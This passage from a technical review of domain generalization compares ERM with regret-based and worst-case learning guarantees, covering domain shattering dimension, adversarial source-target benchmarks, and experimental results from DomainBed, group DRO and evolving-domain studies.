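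Zhou and colleagues measure recovery time, the number of rounds after a shift until the excess risk is below a chosen level with high probability and stays there. If shifts are rare, dynamic regret can be low even when recovery is slow. In the two-domain example, after 50 rounds of A, ERM needs 174 rounds of B to bring its excess risk below 0.1. After 1,000 rounds of A, it needs about 3,470. The copying learner needs one round in both cases, if it sees the exact risk.

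Successive inputs are often similar, like neighbouring video frames, and this slows recovery. In Zhou and colleagues' analysis, a batch of 100 inputs counts as 20 independent ones if the bound on the dependence between batches shrinks by a factor of four with each time step. They measure excess risk against the model that minimizes the proxy loss near the starting point, so a network can recover fully by this measure and still make many mistakes if the proxy is poor.

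## How many domains are enough without feedback after deployment?

A clinic that buys a tumour detector may never be able to update it, either because it has no pathologist to label new slides or because a regulator approved only the version it bought. The detector can then learn only from its training domains, and how much each extra domain helps depends on how the clinic's data relates to them.

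The simplest assumption is that all training and test domains are independent draws from one probability distribution over domains, which *Learn to Expect the Unexpected* calls a meta-distribution. In the two-domain example, each draw could be a fair coin flip between A and B.

A natural goal is then a low average risk, meaning the expected risk on a randomly drawn domain. Dwork, Hu and Shao point out that this equals the risk on a mixture of all the domains, so learning from one example per domain is ordinary learning from independent examples. Knowing which examples share a domain can still help, and *Learn to Expect the Unexpected* uses this information to reduce the computation or data needed to learn decision trees and select features.

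### From low regret to a fixed model

Online-to-batch conversion turns an online learner into a fixed model. Suppose T random domains arrive one at a time, the learner plays b_1, ..., b_T, and the clinic then deploys their average, b̄. Let L̄(b) be the average risk of b, and let b* be the predictor that minimizes it. For convex losses, the guarantee takes three steps:

1. The learner picks b_t before it sees domain t, so that domain is as new to b_t as a test domain would be. The expected loss in round t therefore equals the expected value of L̄(b_t).
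2. By convexity, L̄(b̄) is at most the average of L̄(b_1), ..., L̄(b_T).
3. The best fixed predictor in hindsight has a total loss no higher than that of b*, whose expected total loss is T × L̄(b*).

Putting these together,

expected L̄(b̄) − L̄(b*) ≤ expected regret / T.

*A Generalization Bound for Online Variational Inference* (2019) proves the first two steps in a few lines. *Exploiting Smoothness in Statistical Learning, Sequential Prediction, and Stochastic Optimization* (2014) also describes a version that deploys one of the T predictors at random, so it doesn't need the convexity step. ERM's regret is of order log T for strongly convex losses with bounded slopes, so the excess average risk of b̄ is of order log T / T.

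This bound holds in expectation, so an unlucky draw of training domains could still give a bad model. *Online Learning* gives a version that holds with high probability. *Fast rates with high probability in exp-concave statistical learning* (2016) shows that high-probability guarantees also follow from regret bounds for a family of curved losses that includes strongly convex losses with bounded slopes.

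The fair coin shows how loose the conversion can be. The best prediction is 0, and any other prediction b has excess average risk b^2 / 2.

| Training domains | ERM on all of them | Average of b_1, ..., b_T | Expected regret / T |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.005 | 0.0096 | 0.031 |
| 10,000 | 0.00005 | 0.0001 | 0.00054 |

ERM fitted once to all the domains does best. The regret bound is higher because it includes the losses of the early predictors, which were trained on very few domains. *Efficient Logistic Regression with Mixture of Sigmoids* (2026) acknowledges the same weakness, citing a proof by Mourtada and Gaïffas that the logarithm is suboptimal for logistic regression.

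For strongly convex losses, a leave-one-out argument removes the logarithm. Draw T + 1 domains and compare two ERM fits, one that uses all of them and one that omits domain i. The fit without domain i has seen T random domains, so its expected loss on domain i is the expected average risk of ERM after T domains. The fit to all T + 1 domains has an average loss on them no higher than that of b*. The excess average risk is therefore at most the expected amount by which including domain i would have lowered the loss there. If no slope exceeds G and every curvature is at least σ_min, including it moves the fit by at most G / ((T + 1)σ_min), and each unit of movement changes the loss by at most G. So

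expected excess average risk of ERM ≤ G^2 / ((T + 1)σ_min).

In the mixture game, the 1/t rate applies only to the regret that one more domain adds. When domains are random, it also applies to the average risk of the model the clinic deploys.

### Is sublinear regret a stronger guarantee than ERM's?

Rosenfeld and colleagues say that the regret guarantee is strictly stronger than ERM's when domains are random, because ERM's holds only in the limit. The conversion from regret to risk partly supports them. If a learner has sublinear regret on every sequence, its excess average risk on random domains goes to zero, and it keeps its regret guarantee if the domains turn out not to be random.

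But the leave-one-out bound holds for ERM at every T. For a fixed model and T above 1, it is also tighter than the bound from the conversion. Follow-the-leader is ERM, so for strongly convex losses both guarantees apply to the same method.

Sublinear regret also does not guarantee that the latest predictor performs well. Suppose a learner follows ERM except in rounds 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, when it predicts 1. With the fair coin, this raises its expected regret over 10,000 rounds by at most 6.5. But if training stops after round 8,191, the next predictor is 1, which has an excess average risk of 1/2. Deploying the average of all the predictors avoids the problem. *Efficient Logistic Regression with Mixture of Sigmoids* also describes a method by Cutkosky (2019) that makes the last predictor safe to deploy.

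A guarantee for every sequence of domains may be impossible even when a guarantee for random domains is easy to get, as with threshold classifiers under 0-1 loss. So although the regret guarantee covers more sequences, it is not the best guide to how well a fixed model will do on random domains.

### A bound without curvature

*Finding lost DG* (Li, Gouk and Hospedales, 2022) bounds the average risk without assuming strong convexity. The domains must be independent draws from one meta-distribution, but they may differ in their inputs, labelling rules or both. The loss must lie between 0 and 1 and change no faster than the prediction.

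With k training domains and m examples from each, they prove that, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, every allowed predictor satisfies

average risk ≤ average training loss + 2R_mk + 2R_k + 3√(ln(2/δ) / (2mk)) + 3√(ln(2/δ) / (2k)).

R_k is the Rademacher complexity of the class. Each of k losses gets a random sign, +1 or −1, and R_k is the expected value of the largest average signed loss that any predictor in the class can reach. A class that can match random signs can also match accidental features of the training domains. For linear classifiers with bounded weights, R_k typically shrinks as 1/√k, and the whole bound then shrinks at that rate if m is large.

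The constants matter at realistic numbers of domains. With δ = 0.05, the last term is 0.41 for 100 domains and 0.13 for 1,000. For five hospitals it is 1.8, which is useless because the loss never exceeds 1. Reducing the term to 0.1 takes about 1,660 domains.

The two-domain example shows why this rate is much slower than the 1/k rate for strongly convex losses. If the mean label over the k training domains is ȳ, the average training loss of b is lower than its average risk by bȳ. For 100 domains, ȳ is typically about 0.1 in size, so the gap is about 0.1 at b = 1. ERM predicts ȳ, and its excess average risk is only ȳ^2 / 2, or about 0.005. The Rademacher bound is looser because it must hold for every predictor, including b = 1, and does not use curvature.

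Without curvature, the slower rate can be unavoidable. Suppose every slide at a given hospital has the same label, and that label is 1 at 55% of hospitals. The learner chooses between "always 0" and "always 1", whose average error rates are 55% and 45%. After training on 100 hospitals, ERM still picks the worse classifier about 16% of the time. In general, a learner needs about 1/ε^2 domains to tell apart two averages that differ by ε.

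Li and colleagues conclude that a method proposed as an improvement on ERM should converge faster, at least by a constant factor, or use a class of predictors that provably extends to new domains without more data. Wang, Wu and Zhang prove a lower bound on the number of training domains that any learning algorithm needs for a small test error, and they attribute the disappointing accuracy of specialized methods to too few training domains.

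A low average can still hide a failure at one hospital. Li and colleagues therefore apply a one-sided version of Chebyshev's inequality. With probability at least 1 − κ, the risk on a random new domain is at most

average risk + √((1 − κ) / κ × variance of the risk across domains).

If a detector's error rate averages 5% across hospitals with a standard deviation of 5 points, there is at least a 95% chance that the rate at a new hospital will be no higher than 27%. But the variance across all domains is unknown, and the variance across the training domains may be misleadingly low.

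Li and colleagues also suggest that the same amount of regularization should be best for both the average and the worst case, because the same amount minimizes both of their bounds. But the predictors that minimize the risks themselves can differ. For example, if 90% of domains are A and the rest are B, the average risk is lowest at b = 0.8 and the worst-case risk at b = 0.

### Success on nearly every domain

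Dwork, Hu and Shao instead require the learner to output a classifier whose error rate is at most τ on all but a fraction γ of randomly drawn domains. They assume that at least one classifier in the class has an error rate somewhat below τ on every domain.

ERM on pooled data can fail to keep the error rate within a given limit across domains. In an example from Dwork, Hu and Shao, one classifier has an error rate of 30% on every domain, while another has 0% on half of the domains and 50% on the rest. ERM selects the second because its average is 25%, although it exceeds a 30% limit on half of the domains. They instead minimize the highest estimated error rate over the training domains, which is the single-round worst-case objective with 0-1 loss.

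The number of domains this takes depends on the domain shattering dimension, D, which is defined for a given limit τ and margin α. Here α is a gap between error rates, not a limit on negative weights. A set of domains is shattered if, for every way of splitting it into two groups, some classifier has an error rate below τ − α on every domain in one group and above τ on every domain in the other. D is the size of the largest shattered set.

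For example, let τ be 0.3 and α be 0.1, so an error rate below 0.2 is good and one above 0.3 is bad. The class has four classifiers, P, Q, R and S.

| Classifier | Hospital 1 | Hospital 2 | Hospital 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Q | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| R | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| S | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.45 |

The classifiers shatter hospitals 1 and 2, because all four combinations of good and bad occur. They don't shatter hospitals 1 and 3, because every classifier that is good at one is good at the other. Shattering all three would take eight classifiers, so D is 2. A learner that has tested a classifier at hospital 1 knows whether it is good at hospital 3, but not whether it is good at hospital 2.

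Dwork, Hu and Shao prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ over k random training domains, the learned classifier exceeds τ on a fraction of new domains of order at most

(D (log k)^2 + log(1/δ)) / k.

If a classifier exceeds the limit on more than 5% of domains, the chance that 100 random training domains include none of these is below 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. If the training set includes at least one, the learner rejects the classifier, because another classifier has a lower worst error rate. The learner chooses among many classifiers, so the proof adds up these small chances over all the patterns of good and bad domains that the class can produce. D limits the number of patterns, much as the VC dimension limits the number of ways a class can label a set of inputs. Error rates between τ − α and τ count as neither good nor bad, and handling them adds a logarithm to the bound.

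The failure rate here falls as 1/k, compared with 1/√k in the bound of Li and colleagues. This is because a single domain is enough to reject a classifier that breaks the limit on that domain, while comparing two averages takes many domains.

They also prove a lower bound of order (D + log(1/δ)) / k, so up to logarithms the learner needs about D/γ domains. The two bounds do not match perfectly, because the lower bound is for a slightly stricter error limit and its proof may have to add a few domains to the family. Some addition is necessary because a learner sometimes needs no training domains even when D is large. For instance, if no two domains share any inputs, a single classifier may be best on every domain, and the learner can output it without seeing any data.

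### How the domain shattering dimension relates to VC dimension

D can be much smaller than the VC dimension d if the domains are similar. Suppose all hospitals share one labelling rule, and each hospital's input density is between 0.9 and 1/0.9 times a common base density. Dwork, Hu and Shao show that a classifier's error rates at any two of these hospitals differ by a factor of at most 1/0.81, or about 1.23. A classifier with an error rate below 0.24 at one hospital therefore has an error rate below 0.3 at every other. With τ = 0.3 and α = 0.06, no two hospitals can be shattered, so D is at most 1.

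D can also be larger than d, but only by a factor of order log(1/α). Suppose the learner could shatter k domains. This takes 2^k classifiers, and any two of them must differ in error rate by more than α on at least one domain. About k / α^2 examples from each domain are enough to reveal all these differences, so the class must be able to label about k^2 / α^2 points in 2^k different ways. A class with VC dimension d can do this only if k is at most of order d log(1/α).

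Threshold classifiers, for which d is 1, show that the logarithm is sometimes necessary. In a domain where half of the probability is spread evenly over a row of m inputs with alternating labels, moving the threshold past one input raises the error rate by 1/(2m), and moving it past the next lowers it again. Other domains can use different inputs, so their error rates rise and fall at different thresholds. Shattering k domains this way takes 2^k thresholds, and the differences in error rate shrink roughly as 1/2^k. The construction shatters 4 domains when α is 0.01 and 11 when α is 0.0001.

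Every class that is learnable from a single distribution is therefore also learnable in this setting, but the worst case may need far more domains than anyone has. With d = 100, α = 0.1 and γ = 0.05, d log(1/α) / γ is about 4,600 hospitals, ignoring constants. The guarantee is more useful when similarities between hospitals keep D small, but Dwork, Hu and Shao note that D is generally hard to compute.

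### When an adversary picks the sources and the target

*Rural Readiness*, by Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu, drops the assumption of a meta-distribution. An adversary picks k source domains for training and a target domain for testing, and these need not be related. Since no learner can then guarantee a low error rate on the target, the paper compares the learner with the classifiers that the source domains do not rule out.

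A classifier survives if its error rate is at most β on every source domain. On any target, the learner's error rate may exceed that of the worst survivor by at most ε. In the table of hospitals, suppose β is 0.2 and hospital 1 is the only source. Then P and Q survive, and the learner's error rate must be at most 0.15 + ε if the target is hospital 3, or 0.40 + ε if it is hospital 2. If hospital 2 is also a source, only P survives, and the limit at hospital 3 falls to 0.12 + ε.

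The worst survivor is a reasonable benchmark, even though it may seem easy to beat, because the source data don't favor any survivor over another. Every survivor does well on the target if the sources are informative, but if the sources are all copies of one hospital, some survivor may do terribly on the target, and the guarantee means little.

The learner needs enough labelled source examples to find a survivor. Suppose some classifier has an error rate of at most q on every source, where q is below β. For a class with VC dimension d, Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu prove that the number of examples needed in the worst case, up to logarithmic factors, is

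β / (β − q)^2 × k × (d + log(1/δ)).

Under a relaxed benchmark, a classifier survives even if it exceeds β on up to a fraction γ of the sources. The factor k then becomes 1/γ, for γ between 1/k and 1/4. With 1,000 sources, d = 100 and γ = 0.05, kd is 100,000 and d/γ is 2,000. If β is 0.1 and q is 0.05, the first factor multiplies both by 40. The strict benchmark then requires 4 million examples and the relaxed one 80,000, ignoring constants, logarithms and the confidence term. Increasing the number of sources to 10,000 would multiply the strict requirement by ten and leave the relaxed one unchanged.

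The relaxed guarantee is weaker because it allows more survivors, so the worst survivor may do worse on the target. In this example, a survivor can fail at up to 50 of the 1,000 hospitals.

#### Why the strict benchmark needs so much data

The lower bound uses one classifier that is good on every source, along with k blocks of other classifiers, one block per source. Classifiers in block i have error above β only on source i, so only data from source i can rule them out. On the target, the good classifier is always right and each of the others is wrong half the time. The learner therefore has to identify the good one, which takes many examples from every source.

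In multi-distribution learning, which tests the learner only on the sources, about d + k examples are enough (ignoring the dependence on accuracy). In this construction, a majority vote over all the classifiers does well on every source because the classifiers make their mistakes independently, but it is wrong almost half the time on the target. If the class contains all its own majority votes and β is more than 2q, the smaller number of examples is also enough when the learner is tested on the target.

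#### Why a small relaxation helps so much

With 1,000 sources and γ = 0.05, the learner only has to reject classifiers that fail on at least 51 of them. A random sample of 100 sources has a more than 99% chance of including at least one on which such a classifier fails. The strict benchmark also requires the learner to reject a classifier that fails on just one source, and a sample of 100 would miss that source about 90% of the time.

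One of the algorithms repeatedly picks a random source, draws a small batch of examples and records which classifiers have an error rate above (q + β) / 2 on the batch. It then returns the classifier that exceeded this threshold on the fewest batches. The number of batches depends on d and γ, so when there are many sources the learner can skip most of them.

The factor 1/γ is necessary up to logarithms. A strict problem with 19 sources can be expanded to 1,000 sources by copying each one at least 51 times. A classifier that fails on one original source then fails on at least 51 copies, so the same classifiers survive the relaxed benchmark for the 1,000 sources and the strict benchmark for the original 19.

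This also saves labels when the domains are random. The method of Dwork, Hu and Shao estimates every classifier's error rate on each training domain, which takes on the order of kd labels for fixed margins. Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu show that, once k is large compared with D/γ, every classifier that survives the relaxed benchmark does well on all but about a γ fraction of new random domains. Finding one takes only about d/γ labels in total. The learner still needs access to many domains, but it needs only a few labels from each one it samples.

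### Would a few labels from the target help?

A clinic might hope that a small set of its own labelled slides could replace much of the source data. Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu prove that in the worst case it cannot. The learner needs as much source data as before, up to a constant factor, until the number of target labels reaches order

(d + log(1/δ)) / ε^2.

With about d/ε^2 target labels, ignoring constants and the confidence term, the learner can train on the target alone. For d = 100 and ε = 0.1, this is about 10,000 labels. If the survivors make no errors on the target, the number falls to about d/ε, or 1,000.

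The theorem is about how much data a learner needs to match the worst survivor. A few labels may still let the learner do better than that. In the table of hospitals, with hospital 1 as the source and hospital 2 as the target, P and Q both meet the benchmark. Fifty labelled slides from hospital 2 would usually be enough to show that P, with an error rate of 0.10, is better than Q, with 0.40.

### The worst survivor and the best predictor in hindsight

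The worst survivor can be a far easier benchmark than the best fixed predictor in hindsight. Suppose the clinic deploys Q after training on hospital 1, and hospital 2 then arrives 50 times. Q meets the worst-survivor benchmark every time, but P's error rate would have been 0.30 lower in each round, so the fixed model's regret is 15. An online learner that starts with Q and applies ERM after each round switches to P after seeing hospital 2 once, so its regret is 0.30.

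The benchmark of Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu is more demanding in another respect, because with probability at least 1 − δ the learner must meet it on every possible target, including the first it faces. Sublinear regret, by contrast, allows the learner to do badly on any particular domain. If hospitals 1 and 2 are both sources, so that only P survives, the learner cannot deploy Q at hospital 2 even once without breaking the guarantee, unless ε is at least 0.30.

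## Does ERM hold up in experiments?

Rosenfeld and colleagues support their claims with proofs and report no experiments. A direct test of their claims about ERM would take a deep network through a long sequence of labelled test domains, scoring it on each domain before retraining it, and add up the losses. The test would also need a second network, trained on the whole sequence, to stand in for the best fixed predictor in hindsight. Some sequences should be adversarial, for instance with each new domain chosen because the current network does badly on it.

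Most domain generalization experiments train and test a network once instead of playing a repeated game. They also use deep networks, whose losses are not strongly convex as the theory assumes, and this changes what "ERM" means. A strongly convex loss has exactly one minimizer, but a large network can fit its training data perfectly with many different weights. Which weights it reaches depends on the starting point, the learning rate and when training stops.

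### ERM on DomainBed

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* introduced DomainBed, a public testbed, in July 2020. The first version compared ERM with eight specialized methods on seven image datasets. For each dataset, the researchers hid one domain, trained on the rest and measured accuracy on the hidden one, then repeated this for every other domain. They tried 20 random choices of hyperparameters (settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate) for each method. They ran the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

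They selected among the 20 choices in three ways. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

| Data used to choose hyperparameters | ERM | Group DRO | Best rival to ERM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unused examples from the training domains | 67.0 | 65.5 | 67.2 (CORAL) |
| Training domains left out one at a time | 63.8 | 61.8 | 64.7 (MMD) |
| Examples from the test domain | 68.9 | 68.4 | 69.4 (MMD) |

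CORAL and MMD train the network to represent inputs similarly in every domain. The selection method in the last row requires labelled test data, which a real learner would not have. No method beat ERM's average by more than one point in any row.

ERM also beat the best published results on four of the datasets. On PACS, a dataset of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, it reached 85.7%, compared with a published best of 84.5%. The study attributes this mainly to a larger network, stronger data augmentation (random crops and colour changes during training) and careful tuning, and notes that the same changes might improve rival methods.

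These results are now six years old. In *Rural Readiness*, Dwork and colleagues cite Teterwak and colleagues (2025) for the finding that carefully tuned ERM-style baselines can be highly competitive with specialized methods on standard benchmarks.

Sener and Koltun (2023), in *Domain Generalization without Excess Empirical Risk*, suggest why the specialized methods disappoint. In the published results for the WILDS benchmark, ERM did better than CORAL on new domains in seven of nine problems, but CORAL's performance also dropped less between familiar and new domains in seven of nine. The drop was smaller because CORAL's performance on familiar domains was already lower, since its penalty for differences between domains made it fit the training data worse.

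Sener and Koltun therefore apply the penalty only to the extent that it does not stop the network from minimizing its training loss, and they report significant improvements. Their method arguably chooses among ERM's many solutions. When the loss is strongly convex, ERM has only one solution, so there is no choice to make.

The near-tie on DomainBed does not confirm the theorem that no learner can improve on ERM's logarithmic rate. The theorem is about how worst-case regret grows over many rounds. A method with half of ERM's regret would be consistent with it, and the optimal learner in the two-domain example comes close to that. Even a clear win over ERM on DomainBed would therefore not have refuted the theorem. The hidden domains also lie outside the mixture game, because no mixture of photographs, paintings and cartoons contains a sketch.

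One DomainBed dataset, the coloured digits, is closer to the extrapolation game. When the researchers chose hyperparameters on the training domains, all nine methods scored between 51.5% and 52.0%. When they chose them on the test domain, ERM reached 58.5% and invariant risk minimization, which looks for features that support the same best classifier in every domain, reached 70.2%. Better predictors than ERM's were available, but choosing hyperparameters by accuracy on the training domains did not find them.

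### Choosing regularization by leaving out whole domains

DomainBed's averages favour choosing hyperparameters on unused examples from the training domains. For ERM, this beat leaving out whole domains by 3.2 points. Li and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion. They suspected that 20 hyperparameter choices and three repetitions were too few to tune deep networks reliably, so they trained linear classifiers on top of fixed features, mostly from a pretrained network. A single number then controls the strength of regularization, and the training problem is convex. (With their penalty on the squared size of the weights, it is even strongly convex, although they still score the classifier by its accuracy.)

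Leaving out whole domains gave higher accuracy than the other selection method in eight of 11 combinations of dataset and features, and was at most 0.2 points worse in the other three. The largest gain was on Terra Incognita, a set of wildlife photographs, where accuracy rose from 38.8% to 45.4%. In all 11 cases, leaving out domains led to stronger regularization. This makes sense, because a classifier can use details that hold only in its training domains, and doing so raises its accuracy on validation examples from those same domains.

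The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. About 2.5 points of DomainBed's 3.2-point drop come from the coloured digits, where ERM's accuracy fell from 52.0% to 34.2%, and Li and colleagues did not use that dataset. Because it has only three domains, hiding one for testing and leaving another out for validation means each model trains on a single domain. Its validation accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how a model trained on two domains will perform.

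On PACS, however, the results conflict. Leaving out domains lowered ERM's score by 2.4 points in DomainBed, but Li and colleagues gained 1.4 to 3.7 points from it, depending on the features. They attribute the difference to noisy tuning in the earlier study.

They also trained small neural networks with ERM and seven specialized methods, and measured each network's complexity from the size of its weights and how far they had moved during training. Accuracy on hidden domains varied with complexity, and very simple and very complex networks both did worse. They then saved checkpoints from a single ERM run every 300 steps. Accuracy varied about as much across these checkpoints as it did across the different methods, by around 6 points on PACS. The choice of when to stop training ERM may therefore affect accuracy as much as the choice of method.

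The theory only loosely supports this kind of tuning, because it justifies random linear noise over many rounds, whereas Li and colleagues tuned an ordinary weight penalty for a single test.

### Group DRO against regularized ERM

Sagawa and colleagues test a network on the same groups it trained on, so their experiments fit the single-round mixture game well. Besides the bird photographs (Waterbirds), they used CelebA, where the task is to recognize hair colour in photographs of celebrities. Blond men are rare in these photographs. The third dataset, MultiNLI, has pairs of sentences, and the network must decide whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Negations such as "never" usually signal a contradiction in this dataset.

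The table gives accuracy on the worst group of test examples, in percent, with ERM first and group DRO second.

| Dataset | Standard regularization | Strong weight penalty | Early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 60.0 / 76.9 | 21.3 / 84.6 | 6.7 / 86.0 |
| CelebA | 41.1 / 41.1 | 37.8 / 86.7 | 25.0 / 88.3 |
| MultiNLI | 65.7 / 66.4 | – | 66.0 / 77.7 |

With standard regularization, both methods fitted at least 99% of the training examples in every group, which left group DRO little to improve. Stronger regularization prevented a near-perfect fit, and ERM's errors then fell mainly on the rare examples. Under the strong weight penalty, ERM's training accuracy on the worst Waterbirds group was only 35.7%, against 97.5% for group DRO. Protecting the worst group lowered average test accuracy only slightly, by 0.6 to 2.8 points for group DRO with early stopping.

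For group DRO, these results support Rosenfeld and colleagues' claim that regularization is essential. For ERM, though, stronger regularization lowered worst-group accuracy in four of the five comparisons in the table.

The results are also weaker evidence against ERM in the repeated game than they appear. In the game, ERM would give equal weight to each group rather than each photograph, so the rare groups would count for more. It would also retrain after each round, and if the adversary kept choosing waterbirds on land, their share of the total loss would keep growing.

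Group DRO's advantage may not carry over to new domains. In DomainBed, its average accuracy was 1.5 points below ERM's, mostly because of one dataset, DomainNet, where group DRO scored 33.7% and ERM scored 41.2%. However, group DRO is not designed to improve average accuracy.

### When the next domain continues a trend

One DomainBed dataset consists of handwritten digits rotated by 0° to 75° in steps of 15°. ERM classified about 99% of digits correctly when the hidden angle was in the middle of this range, but only 95.6% at 0° and 96.7% at 75°. In *Evolving Domain Generalization*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2022) studied the case where the test domain always comes next in such a series. They used far fewer images than DomainBed, typically 200 per angle, and varied the number of domains.

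| Accuracy on the next angle (%) | 3 domains | 7 | 11 | 15 | 19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 80.0 | 81.3 | 79.7 | 77.8 | 74.4 |
| Their method | 83.4 | 81.1 | 88.1 | 86.6 | 86.3 |

Training on more domains did not help ERM when the test angle was the next one in the series, but it did help when the test angle was in the middle, with the improvement levelling off at about seven domains.

Their own method learns the step from one domain to the next by training two networks on consecutive pairs of domains. The first network turns labelled images from the earlier domain into an average representation of each digit, and the second has to place images from the later domain close to the right average. At test time, the averages used for the new domain come from the last training domain.

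Wang and colleagues call the middle angle "interpolation" and the next angle "extrapolation", but neither matches the game's definitions. No weighting of digits tilted by 30° and 60° produces a digit tilted by 45°. Their finding therefore resembles the theory's contrast between interpolation and extrapolation but does not test it.

It is more relevant to ERM's upper bound, which holds for any sequence of strongly convex risks with bounded slopes, whether or not they are mixtures. If the bound carried over to networks, ERM's average loss would approach that of the best fixed network even when every round brought a new angle. If ERM's accuracy on the next angle stayed below that of one network fitted to all the angles, that would show the bound does not carry over. The experiments report ERM's accuracy but not that of the single network, and 19 rounds may be too few to settle the question.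 They measure accuracy on one final domain, from which no labels arrive.

Another of their datasets has 30 domains, in which the line separating two classes rotates by 12° from each domain to the next. All methods used linear classifiers, so the difficulty of training deep networks did not affect the results. ERM got 63.9% on the last domain, against 95.0% for the method that learns the trend. ERM's ordinary regret could still be low, because the same point can have different labels in different domains, so any fixed linear classifier does badly on the sequence as a whole. Dynamic regret would be high, as in the two-domain example with the steadily rising mean label. Giving ERM the number of each domain as an extra input raised its accuracy by at most 1.4 points.

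On real data that change over time, ERM nearly matched the trend-based method in one test and did much worse in another. ERM scored 95.8% on school portraits from different decades, compared with 96.4% for the trend-based method, and 54.6% on satellite images divided into 19 periods, compared with 66.8%. Wang and colleagues report each method's best result over 20 hyperparameter choices, so all these figures may be somewhat optimistic.

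### Learners that update between test domains

*Unsupervised Continual Domain Shift Learning with Multi-Prototype Modeling* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues) comes closer to the order of play in the repeated game. Its network trains on one labelled domain, then on the others one at a time. Each new domain provides only unlabelled images, so the network predicts their labels and trains on its predictions. It keeps a separate classifier for every domain so far, plus a store of at most 200 old examples and class averages. To classify a new image, it combines the classifiers according to which domain the image seems to come from.

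One of their measures is accuracy on each domain before the network trains on it, which is when the learner's mistakes would count in the game. On PACS, averaged over ten orders of the domains, their network scored 74.2% and the best earlier method 72.2%, while other methods scored as low as 54.9%. The network's accuracy on new domains rose to 89.7% after it trained on their images.

Sun and colleagues do not measure regret, but it can be roughly estimated from a third figure, the 90.7% accuracy of later versions of the network on domains from earlier in the sequence. If one fixed network could do that well on the whole sequence, the learner's regret would be about 16 percentage points of accuracy per round. PACS has only three domains after the first, too few to show whether regret per round would shrink. The experiment also cannot test ERM as the game defines it, because no labels arrive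 after the first domain.

In *AdaO2B*, Zhang, Dai and colleagues study a recommender system that receives feedback only on the item it recommends. The system learns from this bandit feedback over a series of episodes and produces a new model after each one. The problem is which model to deploy once learning has to stop, since users' tastes may have changed.

The standard conversion deploys the average of the models. AdaO2B keeps ten of them and trains a small network to weight them based on the items currently on offer. For test data from a new distribution, Zhang and colleagues bound the error by a weighted form of regret plus a term that grows with the distance between the old and new distributions. When the distributions are the same and the weights are equal, the bound reduces to the usual conversion from regret to risk.

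They tested the methods on data from a video app, with a reward of 1 when the user liked the recommendation and 0 otherwise. With one of their three learning algorithms, the average rewards were:

| What the system does after the learning phase | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Deploys the last model | 0.544 |
| Deploys the average of recent models | 0.545 |
| Deploys AdaO2B's best version | 0.556 |
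| Keeps updating | 0.603 |

A system that kept updating earned more reward than one that deployed any of the conventional fixed models, with all three algorithms and on both the app data and a synthetic dataset. AdaO2B earned more than the updating system on the synthetic data, where Zhang and colleagues think the updating system lost reward by continuing to try uncertain items. On the app data, AdaO2B earned more than the updating system with one of the three algorithms.

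These experiments are some of the better evidence for the premise of the online formulation, that a learner gains by revising its predictor as test data arrive. They do not test whether ERM is the right way to revise it, because none of the three algorithms is ERM and the experiments measure average reward instead of regret. They also used a model trained on both the learning and the test data to simulate which recommendations users liked, so real users might have rewarded the systems differently.
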